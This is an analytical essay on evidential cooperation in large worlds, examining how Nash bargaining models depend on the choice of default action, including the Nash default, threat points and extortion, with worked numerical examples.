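# The default-action problem in bargaining models of evidential cooperation in large worlds

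## How evidential cooperation is modelled as bargaining

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent can gain by promoting the values of similar agents it will never meet, because its own choice is evidence about what they choose. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs that have identical source code and cannot communicate. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Neither program's action affects the other's, but both run the same computation, so a program that cooperates can be nearly certain that its twin does too.

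Whether this gives the program a reason to cooperate depends on which decision theory is right, and philosophers still disagree about that. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, so it favours defection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes evidential decision theory (EDT) as ranking actions by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. For a program with a twin, this favours cooperation. ECL requires EDT or another theory that also favours cooperation between twins.

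Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied the argument to a very large universe. If the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, it probably contains many agents who reason about decisions much as humans do but want different things. These agents cannot communicate, but one who takes the others' values into account gets evidence that they take its values into account too. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering is left. This person can produce 1 unit of value by their own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who also care about art, science or happiness. Elsewhere, an art lover faces the reverse choice in a world with many interesting things and much neglected suffering. If the two think alike, each does better by helping the other's cause.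 Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality; CLR's *Overview*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives both this name and evidential cooperation in large worlds.

All of this assumes that agents with different values can still make decisions in similar ways. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts this, at least for humans and early AI systems. On DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, and agents who want the same things have little to trade. A bargaining model does not answer this objection, because it is used to work out what agents should do once enough correlation is assumed.

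### Why bargaining, when nobody bargains

Identical programs have one obvious cooperative action, but agents with different values and resources can help one another in many ways. Many of these leave everyone better off, but they differ in whom they favour. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice among them as a bargaining problem, while granting that ECL involves no explicit bargaining.

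Part of the defence is that agents have to choose a compromise somehow. EDT does not determine which one, since many compromises can be dependency equilibria. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each agent's action has the best expected utility conditional on being taken. Economists have studied for decades how to pick one point from such a range, so their work is a natural place to start.

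Treutlein also hopes that a well-supported solution could serve as a focal point, an option on which people converge without communicating because it stands out. If humans settle on a simple rule because it follows from plausible axioms, similar agents elsewhere may find the same axioms and settle on the same rule. Treutlein's candidate is the Nash bargaining solution (NBS), which maximizes the product of everyone's gains. It is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions:

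- no agent ends up below its default payoff;
- no available gain goes to waste;
- rescaling an agent's utility numbers changes nothing, and neither does relabelling the agents;
- removing options that the rule did not pick leaves its pick unchanged.

The NBS also emerges from models in which impatient players take turns making offers. Treutlein adds that Google Scholar searches turn up more than ten times as many papers for the NBS as for its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but concedes that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution is older.

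It is hard to know how much we can infer about distant civilizations from the habits of human economists, and the axioms have critics even on Earth. Nakada (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, notes various objections to the choice axiom behind Nash's result, a version of the last condition on the list, and works with modified axioms that pick a set of outcomes rather than a single one. Treutlein, who did most of the work in 2018 according to the announcement, *report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, leaves out later proposals such as the ROSE value. More fundamentally, the conditions on the list all take the default payoffs as given, so even if the NBS were a focal point across the whole universe, the agents would still need a default to compute it.

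The remaining argument compares ECL to acausal trade, in which agents who cannot interact reach an agreement by simulating one another. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between the two. To work out what a similar but not identical agent does if I cooperate, I have to model an agent that is working out the same thing about me, and this mutual modelling looks much like negotiation. The FAQ *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* argues that the two differ, because acausal trade relies on "I do this for you if you do that for me", while ECL relies directly on correlation. A commenter there replies that the correlation has to survive both agents' reasoning about it, which brings back the mutual modelling. If ECL and acausal trade are distinct, there is one less reason to think that bargaining theory describes how agents form their beliefs, but the agents still need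 a compromise.

### The feasible set, the default and the Nash solution

Treutlein begins with agents who know each other's options and values. That is unrealistic for ECL, and a later version of the model replaces known payoffs with expected ones. Write a = (a₁, …, aₙ) for the list of everyone's actions and uᵢ(a) for agent i's utility. Since the agents cannot affect one another's surroundings, Treutlein mostly assumes additive separability, which means that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's action:

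uᵢ(a) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ)

The values of a total utilitarian, who adds up well-being wherever it occurs, fit this form, but those of an average utilitarian do not. Nor do the values of someone who wants a proof of some theorem to exist somewhere but places no value on a second copy, because the value of one agent's proof then depends on whether another agent has already found it.

The feasible set F contains every list of payoffs x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that the agents can produce by some combination of actions, including randomized ones. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ) is another list of payoffs, the baseline for measuring gains, so that agent i gains xᵢ − dᵢ from outcome x. In a house sale d is easy to identify: if talks fail, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. In ECL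 it depends on each agent's default action, meaning what the agent would do if it took no part in ECL. Treutlein assumes that d lies in F and that some feasible outcome beats it for everyone. Among the outcomes that leave no one below d, the NBS is the one that maximizes

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ).

In Treutlein's running example, Alice owns 10 units of a resource and Bob owns 5, and each can spend them on either agent's values. A unit spent on Alice's values is always worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns, with y units spent in one place worth √(2y) to him. If each spends everything on their own values, the payoffs are 10 for Alice and √10, about 3.16, for Bob.

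That outcome is far from efficient. Suppose Alice and Bob each move one unit to the other's values. Alice still gets 10, nine from herself and one from Bob. Bob now gets √8 from his own four remaining units and √2 from Alice's one, for a total of about 4.24, over a third more than before.

To find the NBS, let A and B be the amounts that Alice and Bob spend on Alice's values, and take (10, √10) as the disagreement point. The quantity to maximize is

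(A + B − 10) · (√(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)) − √10),

and the maximum lies at A ≈ 8.15 and B ≈ 3.15. Each of them therefore spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values. The payoffs are about (11.31, 3.84), a gain of 1.31 for Alice and 0.68 for Bob.

If we change only the default, so that without ECL Bob would use just 2 of his 5 units and leave the other 3 idle, his default payoff drops to √4 = 2 and Alice's stays at 10. Under the NBS with d = (10, 2), each spends about 1.39 units on Bob's values, and the payoffs become (12.22, 3.33). Bob leaves nothing idle in this outcome, and both have the same resources and options as before, but Alice spends almost half a unit less on Bob's values than she did under the original default.

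### From the default to the agents' actions

Alice and Bob cannot check each other's spending, so each needs a rule to follow alone. Under additive separability, Treutlein's Theorem 6 gives such a rule, which is to maximize a weighted sum of all agents' utilities. The result is Pareto optimal if all agents use the same positive weights. If two agents use different weights and the boundaries of what each agent can produce are smooth, the result is not Pareto optimal.

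In the example, suppose Alice weights the two utilities equally, so she spends on Bob's values until another unit would add only 1 to his utility, which happens at 0.5 units. Suppose Bob gives his own utility three times the weight of hers, so he spends 4.5 units on his own values. Alice ends with 10 and Bob with 1 + 3 = 4. If they had each spent 2.5 units on Bob's values instead, Alice would still have 10 and Bob would have about 4.47. Because their weights differ, they trade one utility for the other at different rates, and one of them can always gain from such a difference without the other losing.

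The agents therefore need common weights, and the disagreement point enters through them. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms, log(xᵢ − dᵢ), and the slope of that expression in xᵢ is 1/(xᵢ − dᵢ). Where every agent has a positive gain, the NBS is thus also the outcome that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with

weight of agent i ∝ 1/(xᵢ − dᵢ),

the gains being those at the solution. An agent with a small gain gets a large weight. For Alice and Bob the gains of 1.31 and 0.68 give Bob's utility about 1.92 times the weight of hers, and an agent who uses that ratio spends 1.85 units on Bob's values. With the lower default the ratio falls to 1.67 and the spending to 1.39. (The ratio depends on the units of the two utility functions. The spending does not.)

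When two agents face a straight frontier the effect has an exact formula. Let the Pareto optimal outcomes lie on the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = K, and write w·d for w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. The weighted gains w₁(x₁ − d₁) and w₂(x₂ − d₂) then always add up to K − w·d. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each weighted gain is half the total:

xᵢ = dᵢ + (K − w·d) / (2wᵢ)

This holds as long as the resulting point lies on the straight stretch. Agent 1's payoff rises by half a unit for each unit increase in its own default payoff, and by w₂/(2w₁) for each unit decrease in agent 2's. With both weights at 1 and K = 10, a disagreement point of (2, 2) gives the outcome (5, 5). If agent 2's default payoff is 0 instead, the outcome is (6, 4).

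When the frontier is straight, every point on it maximizes the same weighted sum, so the weights no longer determine which action an agent should take. Agents who guess differently about who contributes what can then miss the intended split. Treutlein shows that this cannot happen when the feasible set is strictly convex, meaning curved everywhere, and thinks it is unlikely in practice.

Other standard bargaining solutions also depend on d. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) reports that all the major solutions satisfy disagreement point monotonicity, which means that if a player's disagreement payoff rises, the outcome either moves in that player's favour or stays the same. Replacing the NBS with another standard solution would therefore change the size of the effect but would not remove the need for a default. The paper also proves that when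 disagreement payoffs are private information and the frontier is straight, no procedure that always reaches an efficient outcome can make expected payoffs depend on those disagreement payoffs. This result does not apply directly to ECL, because ECL agents do not report anything to anyone.

### Adding up normalized utilities

Oesterheld had suggested an approach that uses no disagreement point. Agents put their utility functions on a common scale, add them up, and all maximize the total. This satisfies Theorem 6, since all agents use the same weights. The difficulty is choosing the scale. The familiar method sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. Oesterheld rejects it with the example of a beggar and a millionaire, where equal weights would have the millionaire devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Oesterheld finds variance normalization more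 promising. It scales utilities so that each agent's payoffs have the same spread across the possible outcomes, which under certain assumptions gives everyone equal voting power.

Treutlein illustrates the objection with a small game, Example 7 in the paper. Player 1 chooses between a₁ and b₁, and player 2 chooses between a₂ and b₂. The payoffs are as follows.

| Actions | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
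|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, b₂ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b₁, a₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b₁, b₂ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If all four outcomes count equally, both players' payoffs have the same spread, so normalizing rescales them by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of the sums. The recommended outcome is (b₁, a₂). Player 1 gives up 1 so that player 2 can have 3, and gets nothing in return. Treutlein concludes that a rational player 1 would refuse.

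The example is somewhat special because player 1 can never get more than 0. A bargaining model would leave player 1 out, so the game shows that a normalized sum can enlist an agent with nothing to gain, but not that variance normalization can spoil a trade that could have helped both players. Treutlein argues that a trade must be worth making by each agent's own beliefs, even if agents settle the weights before they know their own position and accept an occasional loss for a good deal on average, because they still have some beliefs about how they will fare.

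Whether the agreement is worth making for player 1 depends on player 2's default action. If the default is a₂, player 1 would otherwise have had 0, so a payoff of −1 is a loss. If it were b₂, player 1 would otherwise have had −3, so −1 would be a gain of 2. Player 2 has no ordinary reason to choose b₂, which is worse for both players, but the payoff table alone does not rule it out as a default. Treutlein's objection to normalization is good, and it already relies on a disagreement point.

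Oesterheld's own test of a fair compromise, which requires that everyone expect the same gain, also depends on a baseline. Oesterheld first defines the gain as expected utility given the compromise minus expected utility given "no compromise", but then doubts whether that is the right comparison. One alternative is to compare "I cooperate" with "I defect", where an evidential reasoner has to count the defection of similar agents as part of the second case. Another is to remove a single agent while all the others carry on cooperating. These baselines can give an agent different default payoffs, and by the formulas above, different defaults lead to different actions. Treutlein lists the choice of baseline among the open problems of ECL. "Without ECL" could mean that every agent serves only its own values, that each does whatever would most improve its share of the bargain, or that some agents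 go on cooperating and leave the others out.

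## First answer: each agent pursues only its own values

The most natural reading of "without ECL" is that each agent would pursue only its own values. For Alice and Bob, this gives default payoffs of 10 and √10. These actions form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own action alone. The same default applies in the later version of Treutlein's model, where agents have only beliefs about one another's values and resources.

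### Types and beliefs

In this later version, each player is a civilization in its own universe. A civilization's type consists of its values and its means of promoting its own or others' values. Each civilization knows its own type but not the types of others, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a civilization of type t assigns to any given other civilization being of type t′. Treutlein assumes that all civilizations derive these probabilities from a common prior, and is unsure how much of ECL would still hold without that assumption.

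Suppose that all civilizations of the same type act alike, and let g(t′, t) be the utility that one of type t′ produces for one of type t. With n civilizations, type t's expected utility is

EUₜ = g(t, t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · g(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types t′. The first term is what a civilization does for itself, and the rest is what it expects from the others. If n is very large the first term hardly matters.

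A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among agents with such beliefs. Under additive separability it is easy to find, because type t controls only the g(t, t) term of EUₜ, and the other types' actions don't affect which action makes that term largest. Treutlein's Proposition 49 states that the equilibria are exactly the profiles (lists of one action per type) in which each type does the most it can for its own values. Without additive separability there may be several quite different equilibria. For example, if two agents each want a proof to exist somewhere, and each would rather do the work than have no proof, there is one equilibrium in which the first agent does the work and another in which the second does.

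Even with additive separability, the equilibrium is unique only up to ties, which can matter. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives an example in which another agent can pay $1 to give us $10, keep the dollar and give us $1 at no cost, or keep the dollar and give us nothing. We can send them any sum. The FAQ points out that we might take the free gift to be their "do nothing" option while they take it to be giving nothing. The Nash default does not determine which is right, because an agent who cares only about its own money is indifferent between the two. If they pay the dollar and we split the gains by the NBS, we should send them $5.50 if their default is to give nothing, but $5 if it is the free gift.

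### A common type and a rare type

Treutlein's Example 54 shows what the Nash default implies when some values are more common than others. Civilizations come in two types, and every civilization believes that any other is type 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 with probability 1/4. Each civilization has one unit of resources, and spending a share s on a type's values produces √s for that type. If everyone serves only their own values, the payoffs (suitably scaled) are 3/4 for type 1 and 1/4 for type 2. The Pareto optimal outcomes lie on the curve x₁² + x₂² = 1.

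The NBS needs a small change here. Following Harsanyi and Selten, Treutlein raises each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability, so that splitting one type into two identical ones makes no difference. The quantity to maximize is

(x₁ − 3/4)^(3/4) · (x₂ − 1/4)^(1/4),

and the solution is about (0.92, 0.39). Type 1 gains about 0.17 and type 2 about 0.14. To bring this about, every civilization of either type spends roughly 85% of its resources on type 1's values and 15% on type 2's.

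If everyone instead left their resources idle by default, d would be (0, 0). The same formula would give (0.87, 0.50), and everyone would spend 75% on type 1's values and 25% on type 2's. The common type is therefore better off with the Nash default, and the rare type is better off with the idle one. The exponents matter about as much as the default in this example, since equal exponents with the Nash default give about (0.88, 0.48).

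### The case for the Nash default

The best argument for this default is that it describes what agents would do if their choices were independent. ECL works through correlation, so removing the correlation is a fairly literal way to remove ECL. Without it, an evidential reasoner would expect the same from the others whatever it did, so it would compare only the direct effects of its actions. Formally, if agents treat one another's actions as independent, every dependency equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (Treutlein, Proposition 41).

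The Nash default also requires nobody to commit to harming anyone, but agents' ordinary projects can still harm others. Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is the older name for ECL), expects that agents will drop some of their earlier projects because those projects hurt other participants. If gains are measured from the Nash default, an agent gets credit for dropping them. In the earlier example with a straight frontier, agent 1 would collect an extra unit if its ordinary projects happened to cost agent 2 two units, even though agent 1 never threatened anybody.

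A third argument is that the NBS computed from the Nash default is a dependency equilibrium (Proposition 53). The strength of this argument depends on how easily an outcome qualifies as a dependency equilibrium.

### What a dependency equilibrium requires

Theorem 51 gives a sufficient condition. Let α be the profile that agents hope to sustain. Then α is a dependency equilibrium if there is some profile β such that, for every type t and every action b open to it,

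EUₜ(α) ≥ EUₜ(t takes b while the other types play β).

The proof constructs beliefs that make α worth sticking to:

1. Each agent is almost certain that everyone plays α. It gives a small probability, 1/r, to everyone playing β, adjusted so that no action has probability zero. Without this adjustment an agent could not work out what to expect if it took an action it was sure it would not take.
2. Now the agent supposes that it departs from α. That rules out the case in which everyone plays α, so it expects the other types to play β.
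3. Departing is therefore worth at most the best that type t can get against β, and by assumption this is no better than α.
4. As r grows, the agent becomes certain of α, but its view of what would happen if it departed stays the same.

If β is the Nash equilibrium, each type's best reply to β is its own part in β. Any outcome that is at least as good for every type as the Nash default therefore passes. The NBS measured from that default is one such outcome, and Treutlein gets Proposition 53 this way.

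In this construction, β serves as the default that each agent expects the others to follow if it does not cooperate. The theorem requires only that some β exist, and usually many do. For example, the NBS gives Alice a payoff of about 11.31 and Bob about 3.84. If Alice refuses to cooperate, she gets 10 from her own resources plus whatever Bob still gives her. So β can be any profile in which Bob spends up to 1.31 units on her values and she spends up to about 0.23 on his. It makes no difference how they use their remaining resources in β, and Bob could even leave three units idle.

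The theorem also supports (12.22, 3.33), the NBS for the default in which Bob leaves those three units idle, because both agents still do better than by serving only themselves. If agents believed in either outcome, they would have no reason to depart from it. Proposition 53 thus shows only that the Nash default is permissible, a standard that is easy to meet. Treutlein accepts that dependency equilibria do little to narrow down what agents should believe. DiGiovanni went further in a later online comment, calling "equilibrium" a misleading frame for acausal trade.

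### Is this what would happen without ECL?

Finnveden uses a similar baseline in *Asymmetric ECL*. Each agent looks for a joint policy that everyone expects to be better than "naively" optimizing for their own values, which means ignoring any acausal reason to help others. Finnveden concedes in a footnote that this might not be the relevant counterfactual, partly because agents could also look for a different cooperation scheme that suits them better, perhaps one that excludes someone.

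One of Finnveden's own examples shows a further difficulty. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. Each believes that following the scheme makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Finnveden suggests that Bob transfer $2.33. Alice then expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and Bob 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, or about $0.17 each.

Suppose we instead measure gains from the Nash default, in which both keep their money. If both cooperate and Bob transfers x, Alice gains x − 1 and Bob gains 5 − x, so the NBS sets x at $3. But Bob then expects 0.5 × 5 − 3, a loss of 50 cents, and should refuse. Proposition 53 does not apply here, because it assumes Bob believes that if he refuses, Alice will certainly refuse too. When influence is only partial, the baseline in which one agent serves only its own values differs from the one in which everyone does, and Bob's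 decision depends on the first, since that is what he gets by refusing.

Gloor's baseline is the priorities agents would have had before they took up ECL. Gloor suggests that agents would ideally weight everyone's values so that all get the same expected gain from the compromise, perhaps adjusted for their power. This baseline may be more cooperative than the Nash default, because people who have never heard of ECL already help one another for ordinary reasons. Gloor remarks that helping others considerably when it takes little sacrifice is a good rule even for those who reject ECL. If agents elsewhere are like this, a default meant to describe their actual behaviour without ECL should include the help they would have given anyway.

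### Before or after agents know their type

Treutlein calculates payoffs after each civilization has learned its own type. Gloor discusses an "updateless" alternative, in which agents keep to the deal they would have made before they knew their position. For example, two brothers sharing a pizza would normally take half each, but if they had agreed on a rule before knowing who would be hungrier, they might have given the hungrier one more.

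In Example 54 this would remove the need for a default. Civilizations that did not yet know their types would all want to maximize ¾x₁ + ¼x₂, so they would have nothing to bargain over. The outcome is about (0.95, 0.32), with 90% of resources going to the common type's values. This assumes that the two types' utilities are on a common scale, which was also the difficulty with adding up normalized utilities.

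Gloor doubts that ECL can work this way because there is no clear original position from which to judge. It might be the moment an agent first understood the decision theory, or a point before the agent knew anything at all. By the time agents consider the question, they probably have some idea whether their values would gain. If they commit because they expect to gain, they cannot infer that agents who expect to lose will commit too. The FAQ, however, suggests that updatelessness makes agents' situations more alike and so makes cooperation easier. Both could be right, since agents who have already adopted the same original position are more alike, and Gloor's worry is about how they would come to adopt it.

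The FAQ also proposes that very different agents could all make the same abstract commitment, to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. This might avoid the problem of matching up their concrete options. But the commitment doesn't specify how much weight each agent's values get, and in a bargaining model those weights depend on the default.

### If agents correlate mainly with their own kind

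All the gains so far depend on agents with different values correlating enough to trade. DiGiovanni, who doubts that they do, has since written that the sceptical case "basically holds up". In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler argues for a similar view. For two agents' decisions to be linked, the agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and compatible evidence. The most likely source of so much similarity is a shared origin, which also shapes what agents value. Buhler admits that the argument relies on intuition. Buhler also treats the link between two agents as all or nothing, which makes it look more fragile than it would if it were a matter of degree.

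Treutlein's model can represent this objection. An agent who doubts that another type reasons as it does can treat that type as rarer, which raises the relative weight p(t | t) of its own type. The table shows how much two equally common types then gain over the Nash default, using Treutlein's formulas for square-root returns and for logarithmic returns with a billion units of resources.

| Weight on own type | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
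|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 3/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 9/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, a moderate bias towards one's own kind eliminates most of the gain from cooperation. Logarithmic returns diminish so quickly that a little help from agents of other kinds is still valuable.

Finnveden reaches a similar condition in a different way. In one example, many agents want paperclips and many want staples. A paperclip agent can make six staples in place of one paperclip, while a staple agent can make one paperclip in place of one staple. Each agent has 20 percentage points of influence over agents who share its values and 10 over the others. A deal is possible if the product of the two production ratios and the two influence ratios exceeds 1, and here it is 6 × 1 × ½ × ½ = 1.5. If influence over the others fell below about 8 points, no deal would benefit both groups.

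If DiGiovanni is right, the choice of default therefore also matters less. In the extreme case, where each type's payoff depends only on agents of its own type, the only Pareto optimal outcome is for every type to pursue its own values, and every default leads to that outcome.

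## Second answer: each agent threatens the others

Under the Nash default, agents choose default actions for their direct effects, but these actions also affect the compromise. An agent gains in the compromise when the other's default payoff falls, so it might pick a default that lowers its own payoff a little and the other agent's a lot. If the two then settle on the compromise, neither has to carry out its default.

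Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* to situations where threats can play a role. He derived his solution in two ways, from axioms and by modeling the negotiation as a game in which each player chooses separately. Both derivations also appear in an earlier paper of the same title that he wrote for the RAND Corporation (Nash 1950).

### The threat game

Treutlein adapts Nash's game to the version of the ECL model with types:

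1. Each type picks a default action.
2. Together these actions produce a list of default payoffs, d.
3. Each type receives its payoff under the NBS for that d.

The threat point is the disagreement point d that results when no type can get a better bargain by changing only its own default action (Definition 57). If μₜ(d) is type t's payoff under the Nash bargaining solution with disagreement point d, then μₜ(d) ≥ μₜ(d′) for every d′ that t could bring about by choosing a different default. The chosen defaults are therefore a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each type's payoff comes from the final bargain, not directly from the default actions.

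Nash proved that with two players the threat point exists and is unique. Treutlein believes that the existence proof carries over to ECL, but warns that there may be several threat points with more than two players.

With two agents and a straight frontier, we can see what makes a good threat by rearranging the earlier formula:

wᵢxᵢ = K/2 + (wᵢdᵢ − wⱼdⱼ)/2

Each agent wants its own weighted default payoff to exceed the other's by as much as possible. An agent therefore benefits from adopting a harmful default if the other's weighted loss is larger than its own.

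If agents cannot harm each other, the threat point is the Nash default. The worst Alice can do to Bob is spend nothing on his values, and she already does that when she serves only her own. Bob could leave some of his units idle, but this would lower his own default payoff without changing hers.

### An agent who loses by compromising

In Treutlein's Example 60, player 1 can help, which produces 2 for each player, or serve itself, which produces 3 for player 1 and nothing for player 2. Player 2 has the same two actions with the roles reversed, plus a hostile one that produces −6 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Adding up the contributions gives the following payoffs, with player 1's first.

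| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 serves itself | Player 2 is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 4) |
| Player 1 serves itself | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

Treutlein's table has (−4, 2) in the top right corner. Changing it to (−4, 4) makes the game additively separable and does not affect the result.

If both players serve themselves by default, d is (3, 3) and the NBS is (4, 4). At the NBS, both players help, each gains 1, and their utilities get equal weight.

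Now suppose that player 2 adopts the hostile action as its default. This lowers its own default payoff from 3 to 2, but it lowers player 1's from 3 to −3. The relevant stretch of the frontier runs from (4, 4) to (2, 5) along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 12, so the NBS is

x₁ = −3 + (12 − 1)/2 = 2.5 and x₂ = 2 + (12 − 1)/4 = 4.75.

Player 2's utility now has twice the weight of player 1's. Player 1 still helps, but player 2 helps with probability one quarter and otherwise serves itself.

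Neither player can improve its bargain by switching to another default. Player 1 would end up with 2 if it helped by default. Player 2 would end up with 4 if it served itself by default, and with 2 if it helped. The threat point is therefore (−3, 2), and the compromise leaves player 1 with less than the 3 it would get if both players ignored ECL.

(Treutlein gives the solution as "(5.5, 2.75)" and the Nash equilibrium as (3, 3). The first pair shows gains over the threat point, so the two are on different scales. On a common scale player 1 gets 2.5 and 3, as Treutlein's conclusion requires.)

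A milder threat might not change the outcome in this game. Suppose player 2's default is to be hostile with some probability and to serve itself otherwise. The frontier has a corner at (4, 4), so the NBS stays there until the probability of hostility exceeds one quarter.

### The axioms behind the threat point

Two of Nash's axioms concern the default actions. Under the first, restricting a player's choice of defaults cannot make the game worth more to that player. Under the second, there is some way to restrict both players to a single default each without making the game worth more to player 1, and the same holds for player 2.

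In the example, these axioms force the outcome (2.5, 4.75). If player 2's only default were the hostile one, it would get at least 4.75 against any single default of player 1's. By the second axiom, it would also get at least 4.75 when player 1 can choose among its defaults, and by the first axiom, regaining its other defaults can't leave player 2 worse off. If we restrict player 1 to serving itself, the same argument guarantees player 1 at least 2.5. No other feasible outcome gives both players this much.

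Treutlein cautions that Nash's proof does not apply directly to ECL. The proof requires a separate set of default strategies, but in the ECL model the defaults and the compromise come from the same set of actions. Treutlein still thinks an extension is plausible.

The first axiom can also be disputed. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor, rejects the closely related principle that a player should never get less because it has gained more actions. Diffractor's counterexample is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent swerves. Adding a steering wheel would leave that driver worse off, because the opponent would start demanding that the driver swerve some of the time.

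Diffractor argues that we might pay a lot to someone whom nature had forced to harm us, yet be unwilling to pay someone who had other options. Similarly, player 1 could accept 2.5 from a player 2 whose only possible default was the hostile one, but refuse the same offer from the actual player 2, which could simply serve its own interests.

A commenter on the post replies that agents can choose any policy, including "just go straight". An agent that judges policies by their results should adopt this one for the case where bargaining breaks down, because doing so leads to a better bargain. On this view a locked-in opponent is plausible, since agents can lock themselves in. However, the policy helps only against opponents who give way to it.

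### Can agents believe in this outcome?

Treutlein proves (Proposition 61) that the NBS for the threat point is a dependency equilibrium, even though it can be worse for some agents than a Nash equilibrium. The proof applies Theorem 51, the sufficient condition from the previous section, taking each agent to expect that the others will carry out their threats if it departs from the compromise. Suppose some type could do better by departing and playing its best reply to those threats. If it made that reply its default, its default payoff would exceed its payoff from the compromise. The NBS never gives anyone less than their default payoff, so the type would get a better bargain, which contradicts the definition of the threat point.

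In the example, if player 1 expects player 2 to answer a refusal by acting on its threat, refusing is worth −3 to player 1, so a deal worth 2.5 is better. But if player 1 expects player 2 to serve itself instead, refusing is worth 3 and player 1 should refuse that deal. The outcome (4, 4) is better for both players than refusing under either belief.

The threat outcome therefore needs a more specific belief than the cooperative one. Player 1 has to treat its own refusal as evidence that a distant agent will hurt player 1 at a loss of 1 unit to itself. Similarity between agents more naturally suggests that if one declines to cooperate, the other declines too. An agent that would punish refusals has some evidence that similar agents would punish them, but this gives other agents no reason to expect punishment.

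### Objections to threats in ECL

The threat point assumes that agents can commit to an action they would rather not take. If player 1 refuses, player 2 gets a payoff of 2 from the hostile action but would get 3 from serving itself. Treutlein notes that the threat point may be the wrong model for bargaining between humans, insofar as they can't credibly make such commitments. A further obstacle in ECL is that player 2 never finds out whether player 1 refused, so it would have to carry out the threat based on a predicted refusal.

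Even if agents can commit, perhaps others should not reward them for it. Treutlein finds it reasonable to assume that rational agents refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not measure their gains relative to an action that an opponent has committed to as a threat. If player 2 can predict that player 1 reasons this way, player 2 gains nothing from the hostile default and has no reason to adopt it.

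Agents in ECL cannot issue threats in the ordinary sense either. Treutlein thinks it plausible that threats matter even less here than in conventional bargaining, but acknowledges that they might be relevant for the same reason that bargaining is relevant at all.

The strength of this reply depends on why one accepts the bargaining model. If one accepts it because ECL resembles acausal trade, then agents are already predicting how others respond to refusal, and a prediction of hostility can have the same effect as a spoken threat. If one accepts it because good axioms create a focal point, then Nash's 1953 axioms are a candidate alongside his earlier ones. They seem weaker, though, because agents who expect to be the targets of threats have a reason to look for another rule.

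### Extortion depends on the default

An agent that wants to refuse coercion but accept fair trades has to be able to tell them apart. Armstrong (2016), in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, describes a situation in which one party can leave the default in place or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if it resists, the first party decides whether to carry out the threat. Armstrong requires the following for extortion:

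- surrender is the best outcome for the extorter, but leaves the victim worse off than the default;
- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than the default or than backing down;
- carrying out the threat is also worse for the victim than the default.

Armstrong's last condition is the one that separates extortion from ordinary haggling, where people also threaten each other, but only with walking away.

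Measured from (3, 3), player 2's hostile default meets every condition for coercion. If player 1 gives in and accepts the compromise, player 2 gets its best result, 4.75, and player 1 gets 2.5 instead of 3. If player 2 carries out the threat, it gets only 2 and player 1 gets −3. Measured from (−3, 2), however, the same compromise is a trade in which player 1 gains 5.5 and player 2 gains 2.75. An agent therefore cannot choose a default by refusing coercion, because what counts as coercion depends on the default.

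People disagree about defaults even when they can talk to each other. In one of Armstrong's examples, managers want to cut pay. The union regards the company's long-standing policy of decent pay as the default, while the managers say that the default is a profitable company and that their industry is in decline. In another example, two people negotiating over food and water will both die if they fail to trade. Neither would let that happen, and Armstrong asks whether something that will never realistically happen can be a default. The same question arises for any ECL default that agents would abandon as soon as they understood ECL.

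Armstrong also suggests that picking some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know what it is. This helps little in ECL, where agents can't announce a default to each other. The later post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* contrasts a threat to hurt someone with a threat to ruin a shared deal, and again attributes the difference to the default point. An ECL agent that only withholds its help is closer to the second case.

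### The CoCo value and its fallback

Treutlein points to Diffractor's work on threat-resistant bargaining as a possible way forward. That work begins with the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, a solution for players who can pay each other. Each player's fallback is the action it would choose if each were trying to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. The players then switch to the actions with the largest total payoff and split the gain over the fallback evenly. This is the threat game on a straight frontier with equal weights.

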